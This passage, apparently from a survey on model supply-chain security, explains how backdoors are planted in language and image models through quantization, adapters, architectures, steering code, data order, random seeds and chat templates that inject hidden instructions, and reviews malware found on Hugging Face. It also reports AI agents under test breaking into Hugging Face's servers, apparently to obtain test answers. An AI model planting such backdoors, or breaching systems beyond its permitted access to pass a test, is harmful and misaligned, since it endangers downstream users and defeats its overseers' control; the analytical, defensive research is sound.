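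| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 45 | 17 | 95 |
| 4-bit quantization (GGUF) | 11 | 92 | 78 |
| Pruning of 20% of weights (Wanda) | 94 | 47 | 46 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 98 | 100 | 94 |

The backdoor was inactive in the published version, so even a tester who guessed the trigger would have seen nothing unusual. After the conversions in the table, each model answered in Chinese in at most 2% of cases when the trigger was absent.

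Across four models, three behaviours and 13 conversions, the misbehaviour appeared at a rate of at least 20% in 137 of 156 cases. The 20% threshold is low for harmful requests, because compression might weaken refusals in an untampered model too, and the main results don't include untampered models after the same conversions. The other two behaviours, recommending a restaurant chain and switching to Chinese, are clearer evidence because ordinary compression would not cause them.

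Gentler conversions were often safe. In the brand-name test, the rate was 3% after 8-bit GPTQ and 2% after pruning 10% of the weights, but 98% after pruning 30%. Changing the example texts that GPTQ uses to decide how to round also raised the rate at 4 bits from 16% to as much as 95%. A recipient could therefore find nothing in one converted copy of a checkpoint, even though the attack would appear in a copy converted differently.

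On standard ability tests, the attacked models averaged 91% to 101% of the original models' scores. The largest had eight billion parameters, making it bigger than the models in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments but still small for an open model.

Conversion also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. An honest intermediary of the kind that Longpre and colleagues describe could compress a checkpoint that passed every test and publish a harmful version. Users would then reasonably suspect the intermediary, even though the original supplier had planted the attack.

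### Checkpoints that capture private data

A supplier may also want the recipient's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024) studied corrupted checkpoints that capture the private data used to fine-tune them, an attack they call a privacy backdoor.

A model's weights can hold data from its training inputs. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes φ(w·x + b) for an input x. If a training step on this input alone changes b by t, it changes w by t times x. Anyone who knows w and b before and after the step can divide the change in w by the change in b to recover x exactly. In ordinary training, changes from thousands of inputs add together, which makes individual inputs harder to recover. But a supplier who chooses the starting weights could try to make some units respond to very few inputs.

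According to Gloaguen and colleagues, Zhang and others showed in 2025 that an attacker can prepare a model so that, after a user fine-tunes it, the attacker can recover her training data from the fine-tuned version. The attacker needs access to that version, so the danger is greatest for users who publish it or let outsiders use it.

Another attack, PreCurious, makes the model memorize more of the recipient's data than it otherwise would. According to the survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker first trains the checkpoint so that it will quickly overfit that data, then adjusts it so that the recipient's fine-tuning takes longer to converge. Longer fine-tuning trains the model on each private record more times.

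Fine-tuning usually reduces the risk from a planted attack, but with these attacks it increases the risk. A bank that trains the model further on its own loan records may weaken a backdoor, but it also puts the records into weights that the supplier prepared. Keeping the data on the bank's own machines does not protect the records if the bank shares the finished model with outsiders.

### Honest models edited by strangers

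Even if the original checkpoint is sound, a dishonest party can plant a backdoor when fine-tuning it. Users face this risk when they download a community fine-tune of a well-known model or pay a firm to customize one. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies outsourced customization as an opportunity for a malicious third party to plant a backdoor.

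Most of the experiments on language models are evidence about this case too. Kurita and colleagues began with a public BERT, and Gloaguen, Zhan and their colleagues altered public versions of Llama and other models, so none of them had to train a large model from scratch. A dishonest fine-tuner has an even easier task if the recipient uses the model unchanged, because the backdoor doesn't have to survive any later modification. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary trigger worked every time until the model was fine-tuned again.

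Adapters let people make such edits with little compute and share them easily. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter contains only 131,072. Zhan and colleagues used LoRA to plant their attacks, so this restricted form of edit is enough to produce all the behaviours in their experiments.

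An adapter's small file size doesn't limit how much its author can change the model's behaviour. Even if the recipient confirms that the base model came from a trusted company, she has no assurance about the base model and adapter combined. She can remove an adapter that is supplied separately, but once someone has added the adapter's update BA to the base weights W and published the sum, she can no longer see the edit as a separate part.

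Users also merge adapters with each other. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes, citing earlier research, that a malicious adapter can keep both its useful skill and its backdoor after a user merges it with harmless ones. Zhan and colleagues show that merging can also activate a dormant behaviour. They merged their brand-name checkpoint with each of four public fine-tunes of Llama by other developers, and the merged models inserted the name in 90% to 99% of answers. A recipient who tested both models before merging them could have found nothing wrong.

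## Experiments with tampered architectures and supporting software

A defender who trains every weight from scratch usually still relies on other people's code for the architecture, the order of the data and the random numbers. Researchers have planted attacks in all three. Some of these attacks end up in a network that the defender trained honestly. Others act only when someone runs a finished model, so they concern deployment.

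### Two backdoors in a network with three weights

Suppose a network answers yes or no from three pixel values, x₁, x₂ and t. The pixel t is 0 in every ordinary image and 1 if the image contains the attacker's mark. The network computes the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃t

and answers "yes" if it is positive.

A supplier can plant a weight backdoor by delivering the weights 1, −1 and 10 for the inputs x₁, x₂ and t, where t is 1 if the image carries a particular mark and 0 otherwise. An image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6 scores −0.4, which means "no", but adding the mark raises the score to 9.6. Fine-tuning on ordinary images may not help, because t is always 0 in them, so training never adjusts w₃, the weight on t. Discarding the weights and training from scratch, however, removes the backdoor, because w₃ then stays near its random starting value. If that value is 0.02 and the other weights come out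 as before, the marked image scores −0.38, which still means "no".

For an architectural backdoor, the supplier writes the 10 into the formula instead:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃t + 10t.

If the recipient now retrains all three weights, the marked image will still score about 9.6. Training could cancel the fixed term only if the training data included marked images with the correct labels, which would push w₃ towards −10. The supplier can prevent this by using (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃t)(1 − t), which is 0 for every marked image whatever the weights are. With this version, the supplier can spoil the model's answer on marked images but can't choose what that answer will be.

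### A fixed path through an image classifier

Gu and colleagues had described this kind of backdoor but had not built one. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, 2022) built one for image classifiers out of standard components. In their most demanding scenario, the recipient copies the attacker's architecture, discards any weights that came with it, and trains the model on her own data.

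In an ordinary classifier of this type, an image passes through convolutional layers, a pooling step that shrinks the result, and final layers that produce the scores. The attacker adds a connection that carries the original image straight to the pooling step. Fixed functions on this path detect a small checkerboard. One function grows quickly if a patch of three by three pixels contains white and another if it contains black, so their product is large only if the same patch contains both. The path adds almost nothing unless the image contains a checkerboard, in which case it adds numbers large enough to outweigh the convolutional layers' output.

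The path has to start from the original image. Since the attacker doesn't know what weights the recipient will end up with, he can't predict what a checkerboard will look like after several layers have processed it.

The researchers first tested the network as the attacker delivered it, choosing the best of 50 trained copies as an attacker could. It correctly classified 80.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but only 10.0% of those with the checkerboard, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A clean network scored 81.4% on ordinary images and 77.8% on those with the checkerboard. A backdoor planted through poisoned data worked equally well at this stage.

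The difference appeared when the recipient did some training. In one test, she fine-tuned a classifier for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. One kind of weight backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the data and another faded slowly, while the architectural backdoor remained. In another test, she reset all the weights and trained the network to recognize 12 celebrities. The weight backdoors then had no effect, but the checkerboard still reduced the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor to chance. In the examples the researchers show, that network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

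The attacker had not chosen Will Smith as the wrong answer. The large numbers pass through final layers that the recipient trained, so her training determines which wrong answer comes out. In the conference version of *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) added an experiment in which the path fed only one output unit. The checkerboard then produced the attacker's chosen class every time, even after training from scratch. The researchers point out that such an unusual output layer is much easier to notice.

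The design also lowered accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, and some versions failed because the model learned during training to subtract the fixed signal, as in the toy network. The researchers then used an automatic search to look for backdoored architectures. A few passes through the data during fine-tuning removed nearly all the backdoors the search found, and the rest needed pixel values that real images never contain.

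### Logic gates that detect any trigger

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these weaknesses. They built the detector from NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise output 1. Combinations of these gates can compute any logical function, so the attacker can make the network respond to any pattern. Each gate needs only a few ordinary mathematical operations and has no parameters for training to change.

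If f(x) is the classifier's list of scores and d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, one of their constructions computes

f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

This is the product from the toy network. It also prevents the network from learning to resist the attack during training, because the output for a triggered image is zero whatever the weights are, so the gradient for that image is also zero.

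Langford and colleagues sorted architectural backdoors into 12 types, according to how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker can choose the network's answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, all 12 worked every time without reducing accuracy. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, but the twelfth was impractical because it made the network more than 100 times slower. Ten of the backdoors needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code.

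When the researchers trained clean and backdoored versions with the same random numbers, the weights were identical to the last bit. A test that examines only the weights therefore can't find the backdoor, however much computing power it uses. But the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense, because a complete description of the network includes its architecture. Anyone who reads the architecture can see the fixed path, so the attacker relies on nobody recognizing it.

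### Whether developers notice

Langford and colleagues tested this hope on 11 students from a university computer science department, five of them doctoral candidates. They first showed participants pairs of architectures, gave them a minute to study each one, and asked which they preferred. Participants chose the backdoored architecture in 33% of the pairs that contained one. This figure is weak evidence about backdoors, because each pair consisted of two different designs, such as AlexNet and ResNet, and participants mostly mentioned simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

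In the second part, the researchers warned participants about architectural backdoors and gave them two minutes to look for suspicious components. The paper reports that participants identified the backdoor in 37% of cases. The results for individual architectures add up to 11 successes in 30 attempts, though the paper's text gives 10. Participants also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean architectures, and what they suspected most often was harmless code that loads pretrained weights from a link.

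Success varied widely between backdoors. Participants found the one in the EfficientNetV2 network in four of five attempts, but only one of eight attempts succeeded on a GoogLeNet backdoor that reacted to a combination of the network's own output scores. Langford and colleagues call the study anecdotal, which is fair. Two minutes is also very little time to read a file that can run to hundreds of lines. The study supports the modest conclusion that a quick look is not enough, but doesn't show how well a paid security reviewer would do. Better measurements would need shared test material, and the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark that marks which parts of an architecture are malicious.

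### Code that comes with a vision-language model

A vision-language model processes images and text together, for example to answer questions about a photograph. Developers often download such a model's code along with its weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues hid backdoors in this code.

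Their method relies on the fact that a model represents an input as a list of numbers at each layer, and that a consistent change in this list can change the model's behaviour. To make a model refuse questions, they collected 32 requests that it refused and 32 harmless ones. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, is the steering vector s. The altered code then replaces a layer's output φ(x) with

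φ(x) + s T(x),

where T(x) is close to 1 if the prompt contains the trigger word and close to 0 otherwise. Every word or part of a word has a number in the model's vocabulary, so T only has to check whether any number in the prompt matches the trigger's.

The table shows results for four of the attacker's goals. For the first two, it gives the attack success rate; for the third, the share of images that another AI model judged violent; and for the last, the share of searches in which the top image showed a woman.

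| Effect of the trigger | Model | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless question about an image | Qwen3-VL | 100 |
| Refuses a harmless question about an image | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 to 99.8 |
| Calls a harmful image harmless | Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 | 100 |
| Draws violence from a harmless caption | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0 |
| Draws violence from a harmless caption | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 52.4 |
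| Draws violence from a harmless caption | FLUX-1 | 91.4 |
| Puts a woman first in an image search | BLIP | 65.1 |

Without the trigger, the captions almost never produced violent images, and a woman came first in 15.2% of the searches. In another experiment, the trigger made both question-answering models identify nearly all cars of other makes as BMWs.

The search attack also did obvious damage. The correct image came first in 34.8% of searches without the trigger, but in only 11.7% with it. For the question-answering models, Briglia and colleagues report unchanged accuracy on prompts without the trigger. However, several of their triggers were words that users often type, so a recipient whose test questions included one would see the model fail. To avoid this, an attacker would need a rarer trigger. The researchers used one for the image generators, replacing a letter with an identical-looking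 one from another alphabet.

This backdoor depends on both the code and the checkpoint. In the researchers' example, the code initially sets the steering vector to zero, and the checkpoint supplies its values. Fine-tuning doesn't change the vector because the code doesn't mark it as trainable. But a recipient who discarded the checkpoint and trained from scratch would lose the vector. Even if the attacker wrote the vector into the code, its direction would have no particular meaning in a newly trained model. Unlike the backdoors of Bober-Irizar and Langford, this one mainly threatens people who start from someone else's weights.

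To notice the attack, a recipient would have to read the model-definition file, which describes each layer and the calculations between them. The attack changes about 1% to 1.5% of that file. Tools that list only trainable weights do not show the steering vector. The Hugging Face software makes users agree to run a supplier's custom code, but users are used to agreeing because legitimate models from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce require it too.

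Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners clean and backdoored versions of this file for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. During the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most participants preferred the backdoored version for each model. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

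The sample was again small and the time short. However, participants had a clean version of each file, which recipients often lack. Comparing it line by line with the altered file should have narrowed the search considerably. A recipient can make the same comparison if the original developer publishes the official code, but not if the attacker invented the architecture.

Someone who can run code on the recipient's computer may have easier ways to cause harm, such as stealing her files. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe their attacker as strictly weaker than one who can execute arbitrary code. An architectural backdoor is most useful to an attacker when the recipient takes precautions against ordinary malware. Langford and colleagues assume that she runs the model in isolation and converts it to a plain list of mathematical operations before using it. These precautions stop load-time malware,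 but the backdoor survives because it consists of ordinary mathematical operations.

### The order of the training data

Attackers can also target the software that feeds examples to a network during training. According to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, Shumailov and others showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling only which examples the network sees and when. The examples are genuine and correctly labelled, but Langford and colleagues explain that the attacker arranges them so that training on them has an effect similar to training on images containing a trigger.

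The order of training examples can affect the result even for a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards a target value, which is 1 for example A and −1 for example B. Training on A first moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B first moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the same two examples produce weights with opposite signs. A real network has far more weights and examples, which gives an attacker many small differences of this kind to combine.

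The data-ordering attack is closely related to the proofs about tampered random draws, because an honest trainer normally shuffles the data with random numbers. Those proofs concern networks with a frozen random layer, whereas data ordering can affect a network in which training adjusts every weight. But the ordering attack comes with no proof that the backdoor is undetectable, and a trainer who records the order of the examples has evidence to examine later.

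The attack works even when someone uses her own data, her own computer and a sound architecture, if she relies on someone else's software to do the shuffling. Langford and colleagues list similar attacks through the loss function, which measures the network's error during training, and through the routines that crop or rotate training images to add variety.

### Random numbers in image generation

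Random numbers also affect what some models do after training. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. With a common method called DDIM, the starting noise z and the prompt c completely determine the final image:

image = f(z, c).

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the function that draws z, the generator's starting noise, with one that always returns noise chosen by the attacker. An attacker could deliver the replacement through a malicious software package, an altered container image (a ready-made bundle of software) or a script on a model hub. The model's weights remain exactly as the developer published them. If the generator also adds random noise at later steps, the attacker can fix the seed, the number that determines all the random draws.

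The researchers report that the victim's computer reproduced the attacker's chosen image exactly in all 100 trials, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL. They measured this with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Exact reproduction requires the victim to type the same prompt as the attacker, and is then unsurprising, because the same model, noise and prompt always give the same image. The attacker benefits mainly by trying many noise patterns for a popular prompt in advance and keeping the one that gives the worst picture.

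With other prompts, the average similarity was only 0.222 to 0.279, compared with 0.066 to 0.109 for ordinary random noise. The fixed noise therefore influenced the image but did not determine it. The paper's abstract overstates this weaker result by describing control that doesn't depend on the prompt.

You and colleagues also call the attack inherently undetectable by existing methods. Inspecting the weights would reveal nothing, but the simplest version of the attack would give a user the same picture twice for the same prompt, which people who use image generators would soon notice. Comparing the installed software with an official copy could also reveal the change.

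The proposed defence, a device that produces random numbers from quantum effects, reduced the similarity to about the level of ordinary random images. It probably worked mainly because it passes the noise directly to the model and so never calls the tampered function, rather than because quantum effects are unpredictable. Noise from any trustworthy generator should work if the user supplies it in the same way.

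This control operates at inference, when someone uses the model, so it could not have changed what the model learned. The experiment supports protecting random number software, but it is not evidence that tampered random numbers can corrupt an honest training run.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A chat template is a small program that formats a conversation for a language model. It marks which words came from the user and which came from the system, and it runs each time the model generates a response. A GGUF file contains both the template and the model's weights.

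In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (February 2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues added a condition to the chat template, the program that prepares a conversation for the model. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the template inserts the attacker's instructions at the start of the model's input, ahead of any instructions from the company that operates the system. Otherwise it prepares the conversation normally. The user never sees the added text.

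Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families with four programs for running them. When the trigger was present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the attacker made the models include a web address of his choice more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of performance without the trigger. They also used the method to take over AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

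This attack needs much less skill than the others. The attacker adds fewer than ten lines to the template in a legitimate file and republishes the file, without training anything. Intermediaries who convert models to GGUF have a natural opportunity to do this. The attack works because the model follows instructions as its developer intended, so Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more reliably may be easier to exploit this way.

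Training the model further would not remove the instructions hidden in the template, since they were never in the weights. Replacing the template with the developer's original would. A company that trained its own model honestly could still suffer from this attack if it let someone else package the model. Findings from public hubs are needed to tell whether people have misused templates in real uploads.

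### What counts as honest training

The architectural backdoors of Bober-Irizar and Langford are the clearest counterexamples to the claim that honest training protects a defender. Even if the recipient uses her own data, draws her own random numbers and trains every weight, an outsider will still know a trigger for her network. The data-ordering attack also contradicts the claim, but it places the backdoor in weights that the recipient's own computer produced. Briglia and colleagues' results mainly add to the evidence about downloaded checkpoints, while DiffusionHijack and the chat templates concern deployment.

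A supporter of the claim can correctly reply that a training procedure containing malicious code, such as an attacker's architecture or data sampler, is no longer the honest procedure Train in Goldwasser and colleagues' terms. But this makes the claim's condition much harder to meet, because the defender has to know that all the code in her training pipeline is sound, including any open-source code, which most practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey used.

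Most of that code comes from widely used libraries that many people examine. Using one is much less risky than copying an unofficial architecture from a stranger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that even standard architectures circulate in several slightly different versions, but believe the differences are currently not malicious. Their experiments show that a malicious version would work, but not that anyone has published one.

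A defender also cannot detect every attack by reading source code. Langford and colleagues cite computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that a program with clean source code can still be malicious, because the compiler that translates it for the machine may add something. They report that researchers have since planted backdoors in the compilers that prepare neural networks for use. A defender who wrote her own architecture and shuffled her own data would still be trusting whoever supplied the compiler.

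## Findings on public model hubs

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious language models. A repository is the page and files through which a supplier publishes a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

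All five attacks used the model's chat template, and two also hid a program at the end of the model file. Since 2024, investigators have found many other malicious uploads on Hugging Face, most of them ordinary malware. Apparently nobody has reported a confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a published model's weights.

### Altered chat templates

Fogel and colleagues had tested template attacks in the laboratory. The five models, which came from two accounts, show that such attacks have also been used on real users.

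An account called timdedid published three identical models. If the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the models' template added a false system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had let the model run commands on her computer as an agent. The phrase was so common in ordinary questions that many users would have triggered the attack by accident.

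The other account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the GGUF file that the software for running models never reads. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the models' templates were harmless until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program.

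Although the title uses the word "victims", Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Both attacks also required more than a download. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the instructions to start it. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when the download count had reached 2,807.

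The attackers advertised their models as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. People who want such a version of a well-known model often have to get it from an unofficial supplier, like the intermediaries in Longpre and colleagues' study. Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected developers to release soon.

### The rate of malicious templates

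Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. But this total includes many repositories in which the scan could have found little. Some models, such as most image classifiers, have no chat template, and an attacker cannot append a program to a Safetensors file because the software that loads these files rejects unexplained data.

ThreatRoundup gives a more useful figure, reporting that Düzgün inspected 572,184 chat templates, which works out to about nine malicious models per million templates. If the scan is relevant only to GGUF repositories, the rate is higher still. An unconfirmed count of 226,310 such repositories would put it at 22 malicious repositories per million. That count is plausible, since Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* found 156,838 GGUF models listed on the site in January 2026.

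All three rates are for a single day. They exclude anything Hugging Face had already removed and depend heavily on two accounts. Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November, so a scan one day earlier could have found at most timdedid's three.

Hodgkinson, who works for the software company Splunk, had searched the templates of about 156,000 GGUF files in January. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 different templates, and he found none malicious. He called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". To save time, his program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it would have missed a program at the end of a large file, but it could have found the altered templates.

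*Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contained code that could run on a user's computer if the user's software had a particular weakness, and four manipulated the model's answers. The audit calls all 24 malicious, but also describes its findings as reasons for review that do not prove a model is malicious. One of the four manipulative templates came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

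### Code that runs when a model loads

In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported on Hugging Face uploads that ran hidden code when a user loaded them. It found roughly 100, according to l33tdawg (2024) in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, though most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a software framework whose older file format allows such code. Many of the uploads seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which also suggests that security researchers uploaded them.

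JFrog's post *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* is about malware that runs when a model is loaded and lets an outsider control the computer. Security companies often call such a program a "backdoor", so the title could mislead a reader interested in backdoored networks.

It is often hard to tell a demonstration from an attack. In 2025 the company ReversingLabs found two models whose code gave an outside computer control of the user's machine. They had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The researcher who found them thought they looked like a test of a new method. However, JFrog's researchers had argued that demonstrations usually avoid harm, whereas code like this exposes the user to a real intruder.

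Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, part of a campaign that began in September 2026. The attacker presented them as small versions of the language model Qwen2. If users agreed to run a repository's custom code, it installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

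The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October but contained no real model. The download count doesn't measure how many computers the repository infected, but other evidence indicates that the attack worked. The attacker's main cryptocurrency account had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably from the same cluster, start mining at the same time.

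This campaign also weakens the argument that concern for reputation deters suppliers, because losing an anonymous account did the attacker little harm. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave, but within days he had published 19 more repositories.

In another case, JFrog found that someone had used an AI agent to build, upload and test malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's report of 24 November. The first upload was presented as a fine-tuned Llama model. Its configuration file directed software to the attacker's code, which was designed to collect passwords and access keys from the user's computer and post them to a repository on Hugging Face. The agent ran the code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and so published its own keys.

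Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The malicious content was in configuration files and code. The first upload also had malicious code in two files that looked like weights.

### Counts from larger scans

Ali and Case (2026) looked for malicious models by running them and recording what they did to the computer, such as opening private files or contacting outside machines. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* covers models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. Ali and Case classified 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face.

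They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One matches the upload in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file of code that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days. The other seems to be the subject of *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026). Its files were named like LoRA weights, but loading them ran commands that gathered information about the computer and contacted outside machines.

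Ali and Case also cite MalHug, an earlier system that identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. The table compares the rates from these investigations.

| Investigation | Items examined | Malicious or flagged | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | 226,310 (unconfirmed) | 5 | 22 |
| Hodgkinson, GGUF files | About 156,000 | 0 | 0 |
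| *Canary*, GGUF models | About 185,000 | 24 | 130 |
| MalHug, Hugging Face models | More than 705,000 | 91 | About 129 |
| Ali and Case, new Hugging Face uploads | 105,000 | 41 | 390 |
| Ali and Case, real-world malware only | 105,000 | 2 | 19 |

These rates measure different things. Düzgün, Hodgkinson and *Canary* cover template attacks, while MalHug and Ali and Case's study cover malicious code. Ali and Case also examined recent uploads, some of which Hugging Face later removed, so their rate should be higher than the rate for the whole site on a given day. Even their figure of 41 is far smaller than the 16,977 flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study, because a flag there could mean only that a file contained an unsafe operation.

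### A fake OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

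The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many downloads were real. The attacker seems to have faked the repository's popularity, and almost all users in Jiang and colleagues' interviews considered popularity when they chose a model.

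HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same malicious script. They were named after large language models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. In all seven cases the malicious code was in an accompanying script, which users of the fake Privacy Filter had to run themselves. Anyone who loaded only the weights with their own software would have avoided it.

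Some attackers use the hub only to advertise. In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 pages for hosted applications and 201 model repositories that promoted supposed cheating tools for computer games. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that some of the model repositories were empty. The malware was on an outside website. Counting these 201 repositories as malicious models would greatly exaggerate how often people tamper with models.

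### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An intruder who could replace a well-known company's checkpoint would be more dangerous than a stranger with a new account, because many recipients trust the company's name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, obtained credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers.

No one has reported that the intruders altered a hosted model. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), Hugging Face said in its first statement that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company had also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. In a later account, relayed in Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face again reported no evidence of altered models. It said that the agents had accessed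 customer content in only five datasets, and this content consisted of solutions to cybersecurity challenges.

The assurance about the models is weaker than the one about the packages because it rests on finding no evidence of tampering, not on checking every model against a trusted copy. Still, the agents were apparently looking for answers to a test, so they had little reason to alter anyone's weights.

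### The search for backdoors in weights

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a published model's learned weights to harm its users. The known malicious uploads relied on code, configuration files, templates or deceptive instructions, and several contained no working model.

Malware hidden in a model's weights is not necessarily a backdoor either. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 study in which researchers wrote a malicious program into the least significant bits of the weights. The weights only stored the program, as a photograph can contain a hidden message.

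The scans could not have found a backdoor in the weights. Düzgün's tool examines templates and unused data without running the model, and its repairs would leave any backdoor in the weights intact. Hodgkinson deliberately excluded weights and training data, and *Canary* does not read the weights. Ali and Case do run the models, but they look for harmful operations on the computer, and a loan classifier that approves a fraudulent application performs none. Their program also generates its own test inputs, which would be very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. All four investigations could have produced the same results even if a tenth of the models on Hugging Face had backdoored weights.

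Someone else might still have discovered such a backdoor, so the absence of reports is some evidence that they are rare. How strong it is depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose there are N backdoored models on the hub and each has an independent probability d of being found and reported. The probability that nobody reports any of them is

(1 − d)ᴺ.

If there were 1,000 backdoored models and each had a 1% chance of being discovered, the probability that none would be discovered is only about 1 in 23,000, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence against there being that many. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, that probability would rise to 90%, and the lack of reports would be almost no evidence about whether the 1,000 models exist.

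Nobody has measured d, but it is probably small. Few people examine the weights of downloaded models, and ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors. A bank that loses money on a bad loan may never suspect its classifier. Crude backdoors would be easier to discover, especially if their triggers appeared in ordinary inputs.

The attackers' motives are a better reason to expect backdoored weights to be less common than malware. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, all of which they could get as soon as a user ran their code. To profit from a backdoor in the weights, they would usually have to wait until someone put the model to use, find out where, and send it an input with the trigger. Attackers who don't care which computers they infect have little reason to do this.

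The argument is much weaker for an attacker with a particular target. Someone who wants one bank to approve his loans gains nothing from mining cryptocurrency on a stranger's server and has good reason to hide the attack for years. The known cases may also overrepresent careless attackers. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of the mining campaign because the attacker left backup files in a test account, and JFrog's investigators learned about the AI agent from the keys it leaked.

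The malicious uploads show that some suppliers on public hubs are hostile and that people download their files. This matters even to a defender who plans to fine-tune a checkpoint, because loading it can run malicious code before fine-tuning begins.

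## Tests of what a recipient can check or remove

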